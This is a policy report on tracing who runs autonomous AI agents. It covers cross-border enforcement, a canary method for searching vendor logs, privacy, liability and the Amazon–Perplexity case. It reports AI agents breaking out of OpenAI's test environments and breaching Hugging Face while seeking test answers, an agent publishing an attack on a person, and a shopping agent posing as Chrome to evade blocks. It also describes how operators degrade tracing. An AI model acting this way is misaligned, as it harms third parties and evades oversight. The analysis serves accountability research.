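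One German investigation shows how working across borders causes delays. Police looking for a drug dealer's cryptocurrency traced about €800,000 to an offshore exchange. The exchange said that the account belonged to a country in south-eastern Europe and that police would need legal assistance from there. When police asked about the dealer's brother's account, the exchange named another country. The money had come from an account in the dealer's mother's name, opened with documents from a neighbouring country but used only from Germany. After a German court ordered the seizure, the exchange took about four months to hand over the money. An agent's operator could unintentionally cause similar delays by using a proxy seller, a host and a reseller, each in a different country.

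In July 2026, American prosecutors unsealed charges against three Russians accused of running Media Land, a bulletproof host whose customers had attacked victims in 21 US states, according to Richland Source's *Russian natives indicted in Ohio court for international cybercrimes* (2026). The three are unlikely to be extradited or tried while they stay in Russia, though police have caught other suspects who travelled abroad, as Сизов (2026) notes in *США звинувачують російських «куленепробивних» веб-хостерів у кібератаках*.

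Most extradition treaties also cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries. Canada could ask for the operator in St Petersburg because stealing $5,000 is a crime almost everywhere. It could not expect even a friendly country to hand someone over just for running an agent without an identifier, unless that country had a similar rule.

A country should sometimes refuse another government's request to identify who runs an agent, for example when the request is made because the agent publishes embarrassing documents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that a country with strong legal protections must not honour tracing requests from one without them, and predicts that agent commerce will split between these two groups of countries.

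### What happened with cryptocurrency exchanges

The nearest precedent for a worldwide identification rule is FATF's 2019 standard for crypto exchanges and similar firms. Its "travel rule" requires an exchange to send the names of the payer and recipient along with a transfer. In July 2026, FATF reported that 83% of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed laws for the travel rule, up from 73% a year earlier.

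In practice, countries apply the standard unevenly. By April 2025, FATF's assessors had judged 138 jurisdictions on the standard as a whole and found 29% largely compliant, 49% partly compliant and 21% not compliant. The standard requires countries to license firms set up on their own territory but lets them choose whether to license foreign firms that serve their residents. Of 80 jurisdictions with a licensing requirement, only 37 applied it to foreign firms.

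Even countries that claim authority over foreign firms have trouble getting answers. New Zealand wrote to 20 offshore firms that served its residents, and 12 disputed that its rules applied, mostly because they had no office there. When Britain's regulator surveyed 150 firms before extending its advertising rules to cryptocurrency, only 24 replied.

Strict rules can also send customers abroad. After India introduced a 1% tax on cryptocurrency transfers in 2022, a significant share of trading moved to unregistered offshore firms, which advertised how little information they asked for. This evidence comes from the regulated firms that lost the business, and the move was a response to a tax, so it doesn't show how many people would leave over an identity check alone. Nigeria also pushed users towards offshore platforms when it barred banks from most dealings with cryptocurrency exchanges between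 2021 and 2023.

A standard for agents would probably be harder to get started than the one for exchanges. Exchanges are companies that need banks and customers, and governments already had an organisation through which they could press one another about money laundering. Many agent operators are private individuals, and no similar organisation checks how countries regulate them.

### Models published abroad

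A country that required developers to build identifiers into their models could enforce the rule against domestic companies, but strong open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro come from China. The EU could penalise a foreign publisher that does business in Europe, but copies already downloaded would stay in use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, examined 24 countries and found that only five had relatively stable arrangements in a broad category that includes the governance of open-source AI.

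Running a Chinese model would let an operator avoid American vendors' identity checks. The lack of a watermark would matter less, because a watermark doesn't identify the operator. A rule on domestic hosts would still cover anyone who rented a machine within the country to run the model.

### Checks at the service's own door

Arbel and colleagues argue that an operator's location matters less if large countries set conditions for access to their own markets. Canada doesn't need Russia's permission to make a Canadian bank refuse unidentified agents. GitHub could demand an identifier from an agent like MJ Rathbun wherever its operator lived. Governments already do something like this when they tell banks, internet providers, app stores and advertisers to cut off unlicensed offshore exchanges. Britain's campaign included taking down more than 1,000 scam websites, according to FATF.

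The bank still has to recognise an agent, and one that logs in with the teacher's password may look like the teacher. Somebody inside the country can also give an outsider access. In Estonia, an unlicensed foreign trading platform got access to a licensed exchange by posing as private customers. The authorities noticed that the supposed customers traded too often and too regularly to be people. A registered agent could likewise place orders for an unregistered one abroad.

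The bank would also have to decide which foreign identifiers to accept. If it took only Canadian ones, it would shut out honest customers from everywhere else. If it accepted issuers in 30 countries and those in just one country didn't check passports carefully, an operator who wanted to hide would register there.

Moving to a country without the rule matters least when an agent needs a service from a regulated company, such as a bank transfer or a phone call. It matters more when the agent needs no such service, for example to publish an insult on a foreign site that Canadians can read or to break into a computer.

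### What an agreement would have to cover

Countries that wanted identifiers to work across borders would have to agree on at least these points:

- which agents and actions need an identifier
- how carefully an issuer must check an operator before other countries accept its identifiers, and how they would drop a careless issuer
- how long issuers and hosts keep records, and how quickly they answer foreign requests
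- when a country may refuse to reveal an operator's name
- what members do about hosts in countries that stay out

No mutual recognition agreement for agent identities existed in July 2026, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. More than half of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had relatively stable arrangements for joining international bodies and aligning standards. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for recognising each other's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders, and about a third had them for agents' permissions, responsibility and traceability. The worldwide shares may be lower, because 13 of the 24 were high-income countries, which scored better overall.

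Current international cooperation mostly doesn't deal with tracing agents across borders. The World Internet Conference wants countries to make safety tests comparable, verify companies' promises, share incident reports and help poorer countries build expertise. It also wants better ways to trace agents to the people responsible, but suggests only that governments explore how to connect such tracing across borders. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a common format for reporting AI incidents, which helps governments compare what happened but doesn't oblige anyone to find out who ran the agent.

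An agreement among fewer countries might be easier to reach. FATF can concentrate on the jurisdictions it considers important for cryptocurrency because they account for about 97% of the world market. Large cloud companies and banks are also based in a limited number of countries. An agreement among those countries could cover most of the services that agents use, though not hosts outside the group.

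## Tracing an unidentified agent after it causes harm

If an agent causes harm and nobody had recorded who was running it, investigators have to work backwards from what it did. Even when a vendor's logs could identify the account behind the agent, the victim doesn't know which vendor to ask. Chocron and colleagues point out that the vendor has no efficient way to find the right session among all those running at the time.

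### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to trace an agent, even for companies with capable security teams. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing took over parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, partly with an open-weight model, because commercial models refused to process real attack commands. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company didn't know which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was a vendor's or open-weight.

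OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on 19 July led it to investigate its own agents, but it at first found nothing connecting them to Hugging Face. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an account on another company's storage service. When OpenAI told Hugging Face, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly said that its models were responsible.

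Investigators find ordinary clues like these after human break-ins. The clues were connected because OpenAI was also investigating and got in touch, which an operator trying to stay hidden would not have done.

A company can hold the records that would identify an agent and have no reason to look at them. OpenAI could have made the connection sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for example, staff traced a suspicious network scan to one of the tests and decided not to stop it. In September, outside investigators found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face weeks before the breach, according to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach*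 (2026).

### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

Chocron and colleagues propose giving the vendor something specific to look for. An investigator plants a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something that the agent will read. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so the signal should end up in the vendor's log. The investigator could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another body that vendors have agreed to deal with. The protocol has four steps:

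1. The investigator places the signal in the agent's path. If the agent answers messages, the investigator can send it one. Otherwise, the investigator has to predict where it will go next, such as the next computer in a network that it is scanning.
2. The investigator notes when the agent read the signal and sends it, with a short period around that time, to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active during that period.
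4. The vendor ranks any matches and checks the accounts behind them. It can warn or suspend a customer itself, or give the investigator the account details through a legal process.

The simplest signal is an exact string, such as the made-up reference number RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. A random code is very unlikely to appear in anyone else's session unless another agent reads the same message. But the code can be lost before it reaches the model, since a telephone agent's speech recognition may transcribe it wrongly, or a browsing agent may summarise the page and leave it out.

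Other signals depend on meaning and can survive rewording. Examples are a caller's mood, the subject of a conversation and the layout of a web page. Many callers are angry, so one such feature isn't enough to identify a session. The investigator therefore lists possible features, secretly picks *k* of them at random, and works them into the text. The vendor uses a classifier to look for each feature, and a session counts as a match if it contains at least *m* of the *k*. The list for conversations had 30 features, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five. Raising *m* reduces false matches but makes the vendor more likely to miss the right session.

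Tracing usually requires the agent to still be running. MJ Rathbun stayed active for days after its attack, so someone could probably have planted a code on GitHub for it to read, though several vendors would have had to search their logs for the code. If an agent has stopped, vendors could instead search for a long, unusual passage that it is known to have read, as long as the relevant log still exists.

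### How often the search finds the right session

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated conversations, on web pages from a public archive, and on an agent attempting 15 purpose-built hacking puzzles. Searches for exact strings found every code that reached the model. The table shows the results for signals based on meaning when the operator did not resist.

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions or pages found | Unmarked ones wrongly matched |
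|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Hacking puzzles | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Hacking puzzles | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

The last column is important because nearly every session a vendor searches will be innocent. If 20,000 sessions were active during the search period, about 2,120 innocent sessions would match at the web setting with 96.9% recovery. At the strictest web setting, only 46 innocent sessions would match, but there would be a 23% chance of missing the right one.

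An investigator who could reach the agent again might plant a second set of features and look for accounts that matched both times. At the strictest web setting, the correct session would have a 59% chance of matching both times. An average of about 0.1 innocent sessions would also match both times if false matches were independent. They probably aren't, because some customers' work will contain many of the features every time.

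The real error rates could also differ. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect, and the false-match rates for hacking come from only 150 sessions. Chocron and colleagues did not search a vendor's actual logs. Their speed test of exact-string search covered at most 13,000 documents, far fewer than a large vendor would have to search.

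Chocron and colleagues found that recovery fell when an operator resisted. Their tests used five features and the first threshold listed for each setting. An operator who didn't know the list of possible features reduced recovery to 83.1% in conversations, but had little effect on web pages or hacking puzzles. An operator who knew the list, but not which features the investigator had picked, reduced recovery to 93.9% for web pages, 71.4% for hacking puzzles and 19.2% for conversations. Recovery stayed highest for web pages because they tend to repeat the same information in several places.

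Using more features helps. In a test with nine features, the vendor still found 84.7% of conversations when the operator knew which ones they were. Resisting can also make the agent worse at its job, because the features are part of the information it needs. In two sets of hacking runs, the agent's success rate fell from 39% to 17% and from 31% to 9%. A scammer whose agent only has to chat might accept some loss of quality, so the protocol looks more useful against careless operators than determined ones.

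### What a log search costs in privacy

Vendors' current rules don't fit this kind of search very well. OpenAI (2026) requires government requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s)", but the investigator is still trying to find out which account was involved. The policy doesn't cover requests from private victims. OpenAI also normally notifies users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids notice, whereas the protocol relies on the operator not knowing about the search.

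The records may not last long either. OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days if a government asks, and for another 90 if it asks again, but otherwise may not keep it. In 2025, before a court ordered OpenAI to save its logs, its policy was to keep the output of paying developers' API calls for 30 days, according to Willison. If a victim took two months to persuade the police to act, the output could already have been deleted.

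Investigators have already found an account in a similar way. In 2025, the administrator of several child abuse sites told an undercover US agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. The government obtained a warrant for the account behind them, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) considers a false match highly unlikely because the warrant specified a prompt and two long answers. The log search may not have been necessary, because investigators identified the suspect from details he had shared himself, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber.

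Privacy advocates worry about "reverse" searches. Most warrants start with a suspect, but a reverse search starts with a clue and goes through many people's records to find one. Police have used geofence warrants, for instance, to ask Google for every phone that was near a crime. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) says that these grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. An AI vendor could likewise change how it stores its logs, which would protect its customers but make the canary protocol useless.

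Demand for AI companies' records is growing quickly. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, 309 in the second half of 2025 (the sum of the categories in its *Government requests for user data*) and 794 in the first half of 2026 (from its *Trust & transparency* page). These figures don't show how many requests involved agents or reverse searches.

A search for a random code is fairly easy to defend, since it should match only sessions in which an agent read the planted text. A search based on meaning is closer to a dragnet. The vendor runs the search, so the investigator wouldn't see unrelated sessions, but the vendor's staff might read the conversations of dozens or thousands of innocent customers to rule them out. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties, record every request, and review matches before acting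 on them. The digital rights group EFF wants AI companies to resist unlawful bulk orders.

American courts haven't settled whether such searches are legal. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained a man's location data from Google. It left lower courts to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. Pfefferkorn expects years of litigation over how the ruling applies to AI.

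### Agents with no vendor

If an agent's model runs entirely on its operator's own infrastructure, the canary protocol can't help, because there is no vendor's log to search. An investigator may not know that this is the problem, because every vendor would also report no match if the signal had been lost or if the vendor running the model wasn't taking part.

Investigators can still use the methods they use against human offenders. Chocron and colleagues think these are good enough for individual cases but too slow if agents cause many incidents, because each one needs a separate search through several organisations' records. The clues that connected OpenAI to Hugging Face didn't come from a log of model calls. A locally run agent could also leave behind a stolen password, a server name or a storage account.

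Payment records may also lead to a person, and an internet provider's records may too if the operator didn't use a proxy. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that an agent needs its user's card details or login to hire people through sites such as Fiverr or Upwork. The site may therefore have a name or a payment to trace.

If these leads produce a suspect, the suspect's computer may hold better evidence than a vendor would have. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found that a standard OpenClaw installation keeps nearly all of the agent's data in one hidden folder, including its settings, its memory, the operator's keys for model vendors, and a full history of its conversations and tool use. That history could show whether the operator ordered an attack or only found out about it later. It should also contain any canary, a code planted by an investigator, which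 might help confirm that police had the right machine even when no vendor was involved.

The program that runs the model can also leave traces. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examined three popular ones, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, by comparing copies of a computer's disk from before and after installing them. The researchers also copied the computer's working memory during conversations with the models, because it can hold prompts that the software never saves to disk. Police may lose these prompts if they switch off a suspect's computer before copying its memory.

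This evidence is useful only after investigators have found the computer. If a locally run agent used free accounts through a proxy and never paid for anything, investigators may not find out which computer to seize.

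## What the law can demand of people who run unidentified agents

Finding an operator doesn't settle whether they broke any law. Some laws impose duties that apply even if the agent never harms anybody, such as registering it, disclosing that it is an AI or keeping records. Others make the operator pay or go to prison after the agent does harm. Liability applies whether or not the agent has an identifier, but the victim has to know whom to sue.

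### Duties before any harm

The best-known disclosure rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies and people who develop AI systems that deal directly with the public must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and disclosure of deepfakes and of some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

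The Act exempts much free and open-source software from its rules, but not from Article 50. The duties of a "deployer", the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, do not apply to purely personal, non-professional use. OpenClaw's developers might therefore have to build in a disclosure while a hobbyist who runs the program has no duties. But it is unclear whether a framework that does nothing until the user adds a model counts as an AI system. Someone who assembles and modifies an agent might also count as its developer, and the personal-use exemption does not cover developers' duties.

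American states have narrower rules, mostly about protecting customers.

| Rule | Who must disclose | When | An agent run as a hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Developers of systems that deal directly with people | Unless it is obvious that the system is an AI | The operator is probably exempt, but the developer may not be |
| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot to mislead people about its being one | To sell something or influence a vote | Covered only if it does one of those things |
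| Utah's AI disclosure law | Businesses dealing with consumers, and licensed professionals | When a customer clearly asks, or at the start of some high-risk professional services | Not covered |
| Maine's chatbot law | Anyone using a chatbot in trade | If a reasonable consumer might take it for a person | Not covered |

MJ Rathbun wasn't selling anything or campaigning in an election, so the state laws would probably not have applied to it. They would not have helped Shambaugh much anyway, because all four rules are about whether people know they are dealing with a machine, and he had already worked that out. None of them requires the agent to name its operator.

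The EU Act requires registration and record-keeping for some systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A personal assistant is not normally one of them. The mandatory registration Arbel and colleagues propose would be a new kind of duty for most operators.

In the United States, such a duty might also conflict with the right to speak anonymously. In 1995, the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous election leaflets. A law that made every agent publish its operator's name would probably face a similar challenge. A rule limited to payments or phone calls, or one that kept the name sealed until a court asked for it, would be easier to defend.

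### When an agent does something its operator didn't expect

An operator can be liable for harm they never intended if they were negligent, meaning they took less care than a reasonable person would have and this caused foreseeable harm. They don't need to have foreseen exactly what the agent would do. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose making an agent ask before it publishes anything would take $50 worth of an operator's time and cut the chance of a $20,000 harm from 5% to 1%. The precaution would prevent $800 of expected harm, so skipping it looks negligent.

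These figures are invented, and a real court would have little evidence about how often agents misbehave or what careful operators do. As more incidents become public, operators will find it harder to use surprise as an excuse. The excuse is even weaker for an operator who knows what the agent has done and leaves it running, as MJ Rathbun's operator did for six days. A California law in force since January 2026 also stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

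Strict liability would remove that argument, because the operator would have to pay for the harm however careful they had been. Courts already apply it to people who keep wild animals or use explosives. Fagan, a law professor, considers it for AI in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026). In his example, a company's agent sets up a second business without being told to. Fagan thinks a strict standard could make the company responsible even if it could not have foreseen or prevented this. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general rule of this kind for individuals who use AI. Such a rule would spare victims from proving what went wrong inside an agent, but it could bankrupt a careful hobbyist over one freak accident.

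For most serious offences, a prosecutor must show more than carelessness. The defendant must have intended the result, known it would happen or consciously ignored a serious risk. If an operator tells an agent to get a refund "however you can" and it breaks into the shop's computer, the instruction alone probably doesn't prove that the operator intended a break-in. The case would be stronger if the operator knew the agent had done the same thing the week before. Refusing to read the logs doesn't always protect an operator, because American federal courts treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out.

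Some harmful acts may not lead to any liability. To win a defamation case, Shambaugh would have needed to show that the post made false statements of fact about him, and a court might treat accusations of prejudice and insecurity as opinion. He might therefore have had no legal claim even if a perfect identity scheme had let him identify the person running the agent.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

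The leading American case about an unidentified agent concerns a company's product, the Assistant, which is an optional agent in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking* reports that Amazon alleges Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon then blocked Comet by its digital fingerprint, and Perplexity released an update that got around the block, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

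Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which suspended the injunction during the appeal (Jones Day, 2026).

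On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. They looked closely at how the Assistant works:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's browser, which is the only part of the system in contact with Amazon, carries them out.

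The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges took this to mean a person and held that the Assistant was a tool. Perplexity's servers never entered Amazon's, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) adds that the judges resolved any ambiguity against liability, as courts do with criminal statutes, partly because Amazon's reading could have made its own customers criminals. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

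The ruling is narrow. It doesn't establish a right to run an agent without identifying it, because the refusal to send the string did not decide the appeal. The judges considered only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that they did not decide whether the access was authorised or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires. Cooley notes that the result might differ if a company had more control over its agent, or if its servers contacted the website directly.

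Amazon still has other possible claims. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists interference with Amazon's property or business relationships, and violation of the federal ban on getting around technical protections for copyrighted work. Amazon can also enforce its terms of service, which Ropes & Gray shows can be effective, citing an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

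Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse, saying that Muse also didn't identify itself and that customers who used it were breaking Amazon's terms. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

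### What the ruling means for individual users

If the user is the one who accesses a website, the user may also be liable. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to make using Perplexity's Assistant a crime, but they didn't rule on a claim against a user. They also noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Amazon seems much more likely to close a customer's account than to sue the customer.

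The same reasoning probably applies even more strongly to a self-hosted agent. OpenClaw's developers don't direct each click from their own servers, so a court would have little reason to say that they, rather than the operator, had accessed a site. The operator would then be the right person to sue, but the website would still have to find them. Amazon knows its customers because they log in and have agreed to its terms. A site has neither advantage when an agent visits without an account.

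Ropes & Gray advises AI companies that hacking claims are less likely if the user's device stays the point of contact with other sites. Companies that follow this advice may shift some legal risk from themselves to individuals who are harder to find and have less money. Digital rights groups still welcomed the decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the case, called it a win for user control and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms.

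Goldman sees a difficult choice. If websites could forbid agents just by saying so in their terms, people might break the law by not reading the terms of every site they visit. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and websites need some legal way to turn visitors away.

### Agents with no traceable owner

An agent may also have no identifiable owner. Fagan gives three ways this could happen: the owner loses track of the agent, another agent creates it without recording its origin, or somebody deliberately designs it to be untraceable. In the last case, the owner may want to avoid tax or liability, for instance by making the agent appear independent while it secretly sends its earnings to the owner.

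Fagan would use old rules of property law to give each of these agents an owner who can pay its taxes and debts:

- If an agent can be traced to its creator, the creator owns it, along with any further agents it creates. Similarly, a farmer owns the calf of a cow they own.
- If an untraceable agent is on a private server that one person or company uses, that user owns it.
- If an untraceable agent is on a large cloud service, it belongs to whoever first takes control of it, like a wild animal that belongs to the hunter who catches it. The cloud company doesn't get it automatically, because it neither attracted the agent nor controls it.
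- If nobody would gain by capturing a harmful agent, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

He rejects letting an agent own itself because it could avoid its debts by making untraceable agents of its own. He also opposes automatic government ownership because it would remove the competition to capture agents quickly.

The proposal is most convincing for an abandoned agent that does something useful. Somebody would have a reason to take over a profitable newsletter and pay its taxes. People would have less reason to take over a harmful agent, especially if they might have to pay for what it did before. Unlike a wild animal, software can also be copied easily, so capturing one copy may leave others running. Under the private-server rule, someone whose server was broken into could become the owner of an agent that had copied itself there. Fagan suggests that the server's owner could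 switch the agent off and that insurance could cover the costs.

Bounty hunters might break into the wrong customer's account, or release their own agents and then capture them for the reward. Fagan acknowledges that current law and cloud contracts forbid hacking into accounts, but says they could change to permit captures. A government would need to be very careful about whom it allowed to make them.

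These rules would not have suited MJ Rathbun, because it had an operator all along who controlled its machine and accounts. Giving a stranger legal ownership of the agent would not have stopped it or compensated Shambaugh.

### How much a penalty deters

An operator's expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being found. If the penalty is $20,000 and the chance is 50%, the expected penalty is $10,000. If the chance is 2%, the expected penalty is $400. An operator with only $2,000 can't pay more than that, so the calculation uses the smaller of what they owe and what they have.

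The table applies this to the $50 precaution above, which cuts the chance of a $20,000 harm by four percentage points. The last column shows how much an operator who cared only about money would save, on average, by taking it.

| Operator | Chance of being found | Most they could pay | Expected penalty if the harm happens | Expected saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable, with savings | 50% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $400 |
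| Traceable, with little money | 50% | $2,000 | $1,000 | $40 |
| Hidden, with savings | 2% | $20,000 | $400 | $16 |
| Hidden, with little money | 2% | $2,000 | $40 | $1.60 |

Only the first operator saves more than the $50 the precaution costs. The others would do better financially by skipping it, although it would prevent $800 of expected harm. Real people also care about their reputations and about not hurting anyone, so many would take the precaution anyway. The threat of prison also applies to operators without savings, but only if a prosecutor can prove a crime.

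Raising the penalty would make the precaution worth $50 to the hidden operator with savings only if the penalty exceeded $62,500 and the operator had that much money. Research on crime also generally finds that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the punishment.

### Insurance, concealment and framework developers

Compulsory insurance would compensate victims even when the operator can't pay. Insurers could charge more for agents that publish or spend money without asking. They would also want to know who their customers were, so they could issue identifiers too. But operators who are hiding wouldn't buy a policy. Roughly one American driver in seven is uninsured, even though cars have number plates and police patrol the roads. Insurers also have little experience from which to set a price.

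In the UK, insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured and untraced drivers. Model vendors and cloud hosts could pay into a similar fund for victims of untraced agents. Their honest customers would bear much of the cost, and the fund wouldn't deter anyone, but victims could be compensated without finding the operator.

A law could add a penalty for concealment. Under US law, someone who knowingly registers a domain under false details and uses it to commit a felony can have the maximum prison sentence doubled or raised by seven years, whichever increase is smaller. A similar rule for agents would apply only to people convicted of a serious crime, so unlike a general ban on running agents anonymously, it would not affect journalists or ordinary VPN users.

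Heavier penalties for concealment may also discourage an operator from coming forward. Hit-and-run laws offer a better model, because they require drivers to stop and give their names after an accident, even if they were not at fault. The law could likewise require operators who learn that their agent has harmed someone to stop the agent, keep its logs and contact the victim. Operators who did so promptly could face a smaller penalty. This would probably encourage people who are embarrassed or frightened to come forward, but would have much less effect on those who are confident that nobody will find them.

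Framework developers are easier to find than operators, so a law could require them to build frameworks that label agents by default, keep a local log and ask before an agent publishes anything. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Volunteers who give a framework away are therefore unlikely to owe damages under those rules.

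Removing that exclusion might lead volunteers to stop publishing their work, and operators could still undo the new defaults. A fairer test might be how much help a developer continues to give. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As he interprets the murky facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG also relayed their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. A developer that does something similar for agents has customers, servers and probably payment records, so a court could reasonably expect more of it than of a volunteer who only publishes code.

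## What untraceable home-built firearms show, and where the comparison fails

American gun law has tried regulating suppliers when their customers are hard to find. A licensed manufacturer must put a serial number on each gun, and a licensed dealer must check the buyer's background and record the sale. If police find the gun at a crime scene, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can trace the number from the manufacturer to the dealer to the first buyer. Guns assembled from kits or printed at home often have no serial number, so people call them "ghost guns". From 2017 to 2021, the government traced only about 1% of the home-built guns that police submitted, according to USAFacts' *Ghost guns sent to the ATF have more than tripled since 2019*. Investigators face the same problem with a locally run agent that has no identifier.

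A serial number doesn't always lead to the right person either. The Justice Department reports that in nearly 56% of trace requests from 2022 and 2023, the person who had the gun was not the person who bought it. Police can still question the buyer, just as they can question the registered holder of an account that has changed hands.

Supporters of agent identifiers have used more favorable comparisons, such as credit cards and HTTPS. It is unclear whether any writer on AI policy has worked through the comparison with home-built guns. The gun comparison fits people who refuse identifiers better than HTTPS does, because some people want a ghost gun so that nobody can trace it.

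### Kits, the 2022 rule and the courts

People built their own guns long before companies sold kits, usually starting from a numbered frame or receiver, the core part that federal law treats as a firearm in itself. Kit companies sold these parts slightly unfinished and argued that they were therefore not firearms, so buyers needed no background check and sellers kept no sales records for police to search. *California's Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* (2024), from the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention, cites court documents showing that one company sold more than 200,000 kits into the state in about six years. California police recovered three ghost guns in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, at least 18.5% of all the guns they linked to suspected crimes that year.

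An ATF rule that took effect in August 2022 treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun. Companies that sell such kits must have a licence, put serial numbers on the parts, run background checks on buyers and keep records. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, points out that anyone who may legally own a gun can still buy a kit and finish it at home.

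In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld ATF's "ghost gun" rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The majority held that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers at least some kits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Kits that need more expertise or special tools to finish may fall outside the rule, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The justices considered whether ATF had the authority to make the rule, but not whether the rule was constitutional.

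A federal judge in Texas took up that second question and ruled on 17 August 2026 that the rule violates the right to bear arms and is too vague. Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reports that the order protects only the manufacturer Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and covers only some of the company's products. The order also protects people who join the group later, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), so a customer might qualify by paying for a membership.

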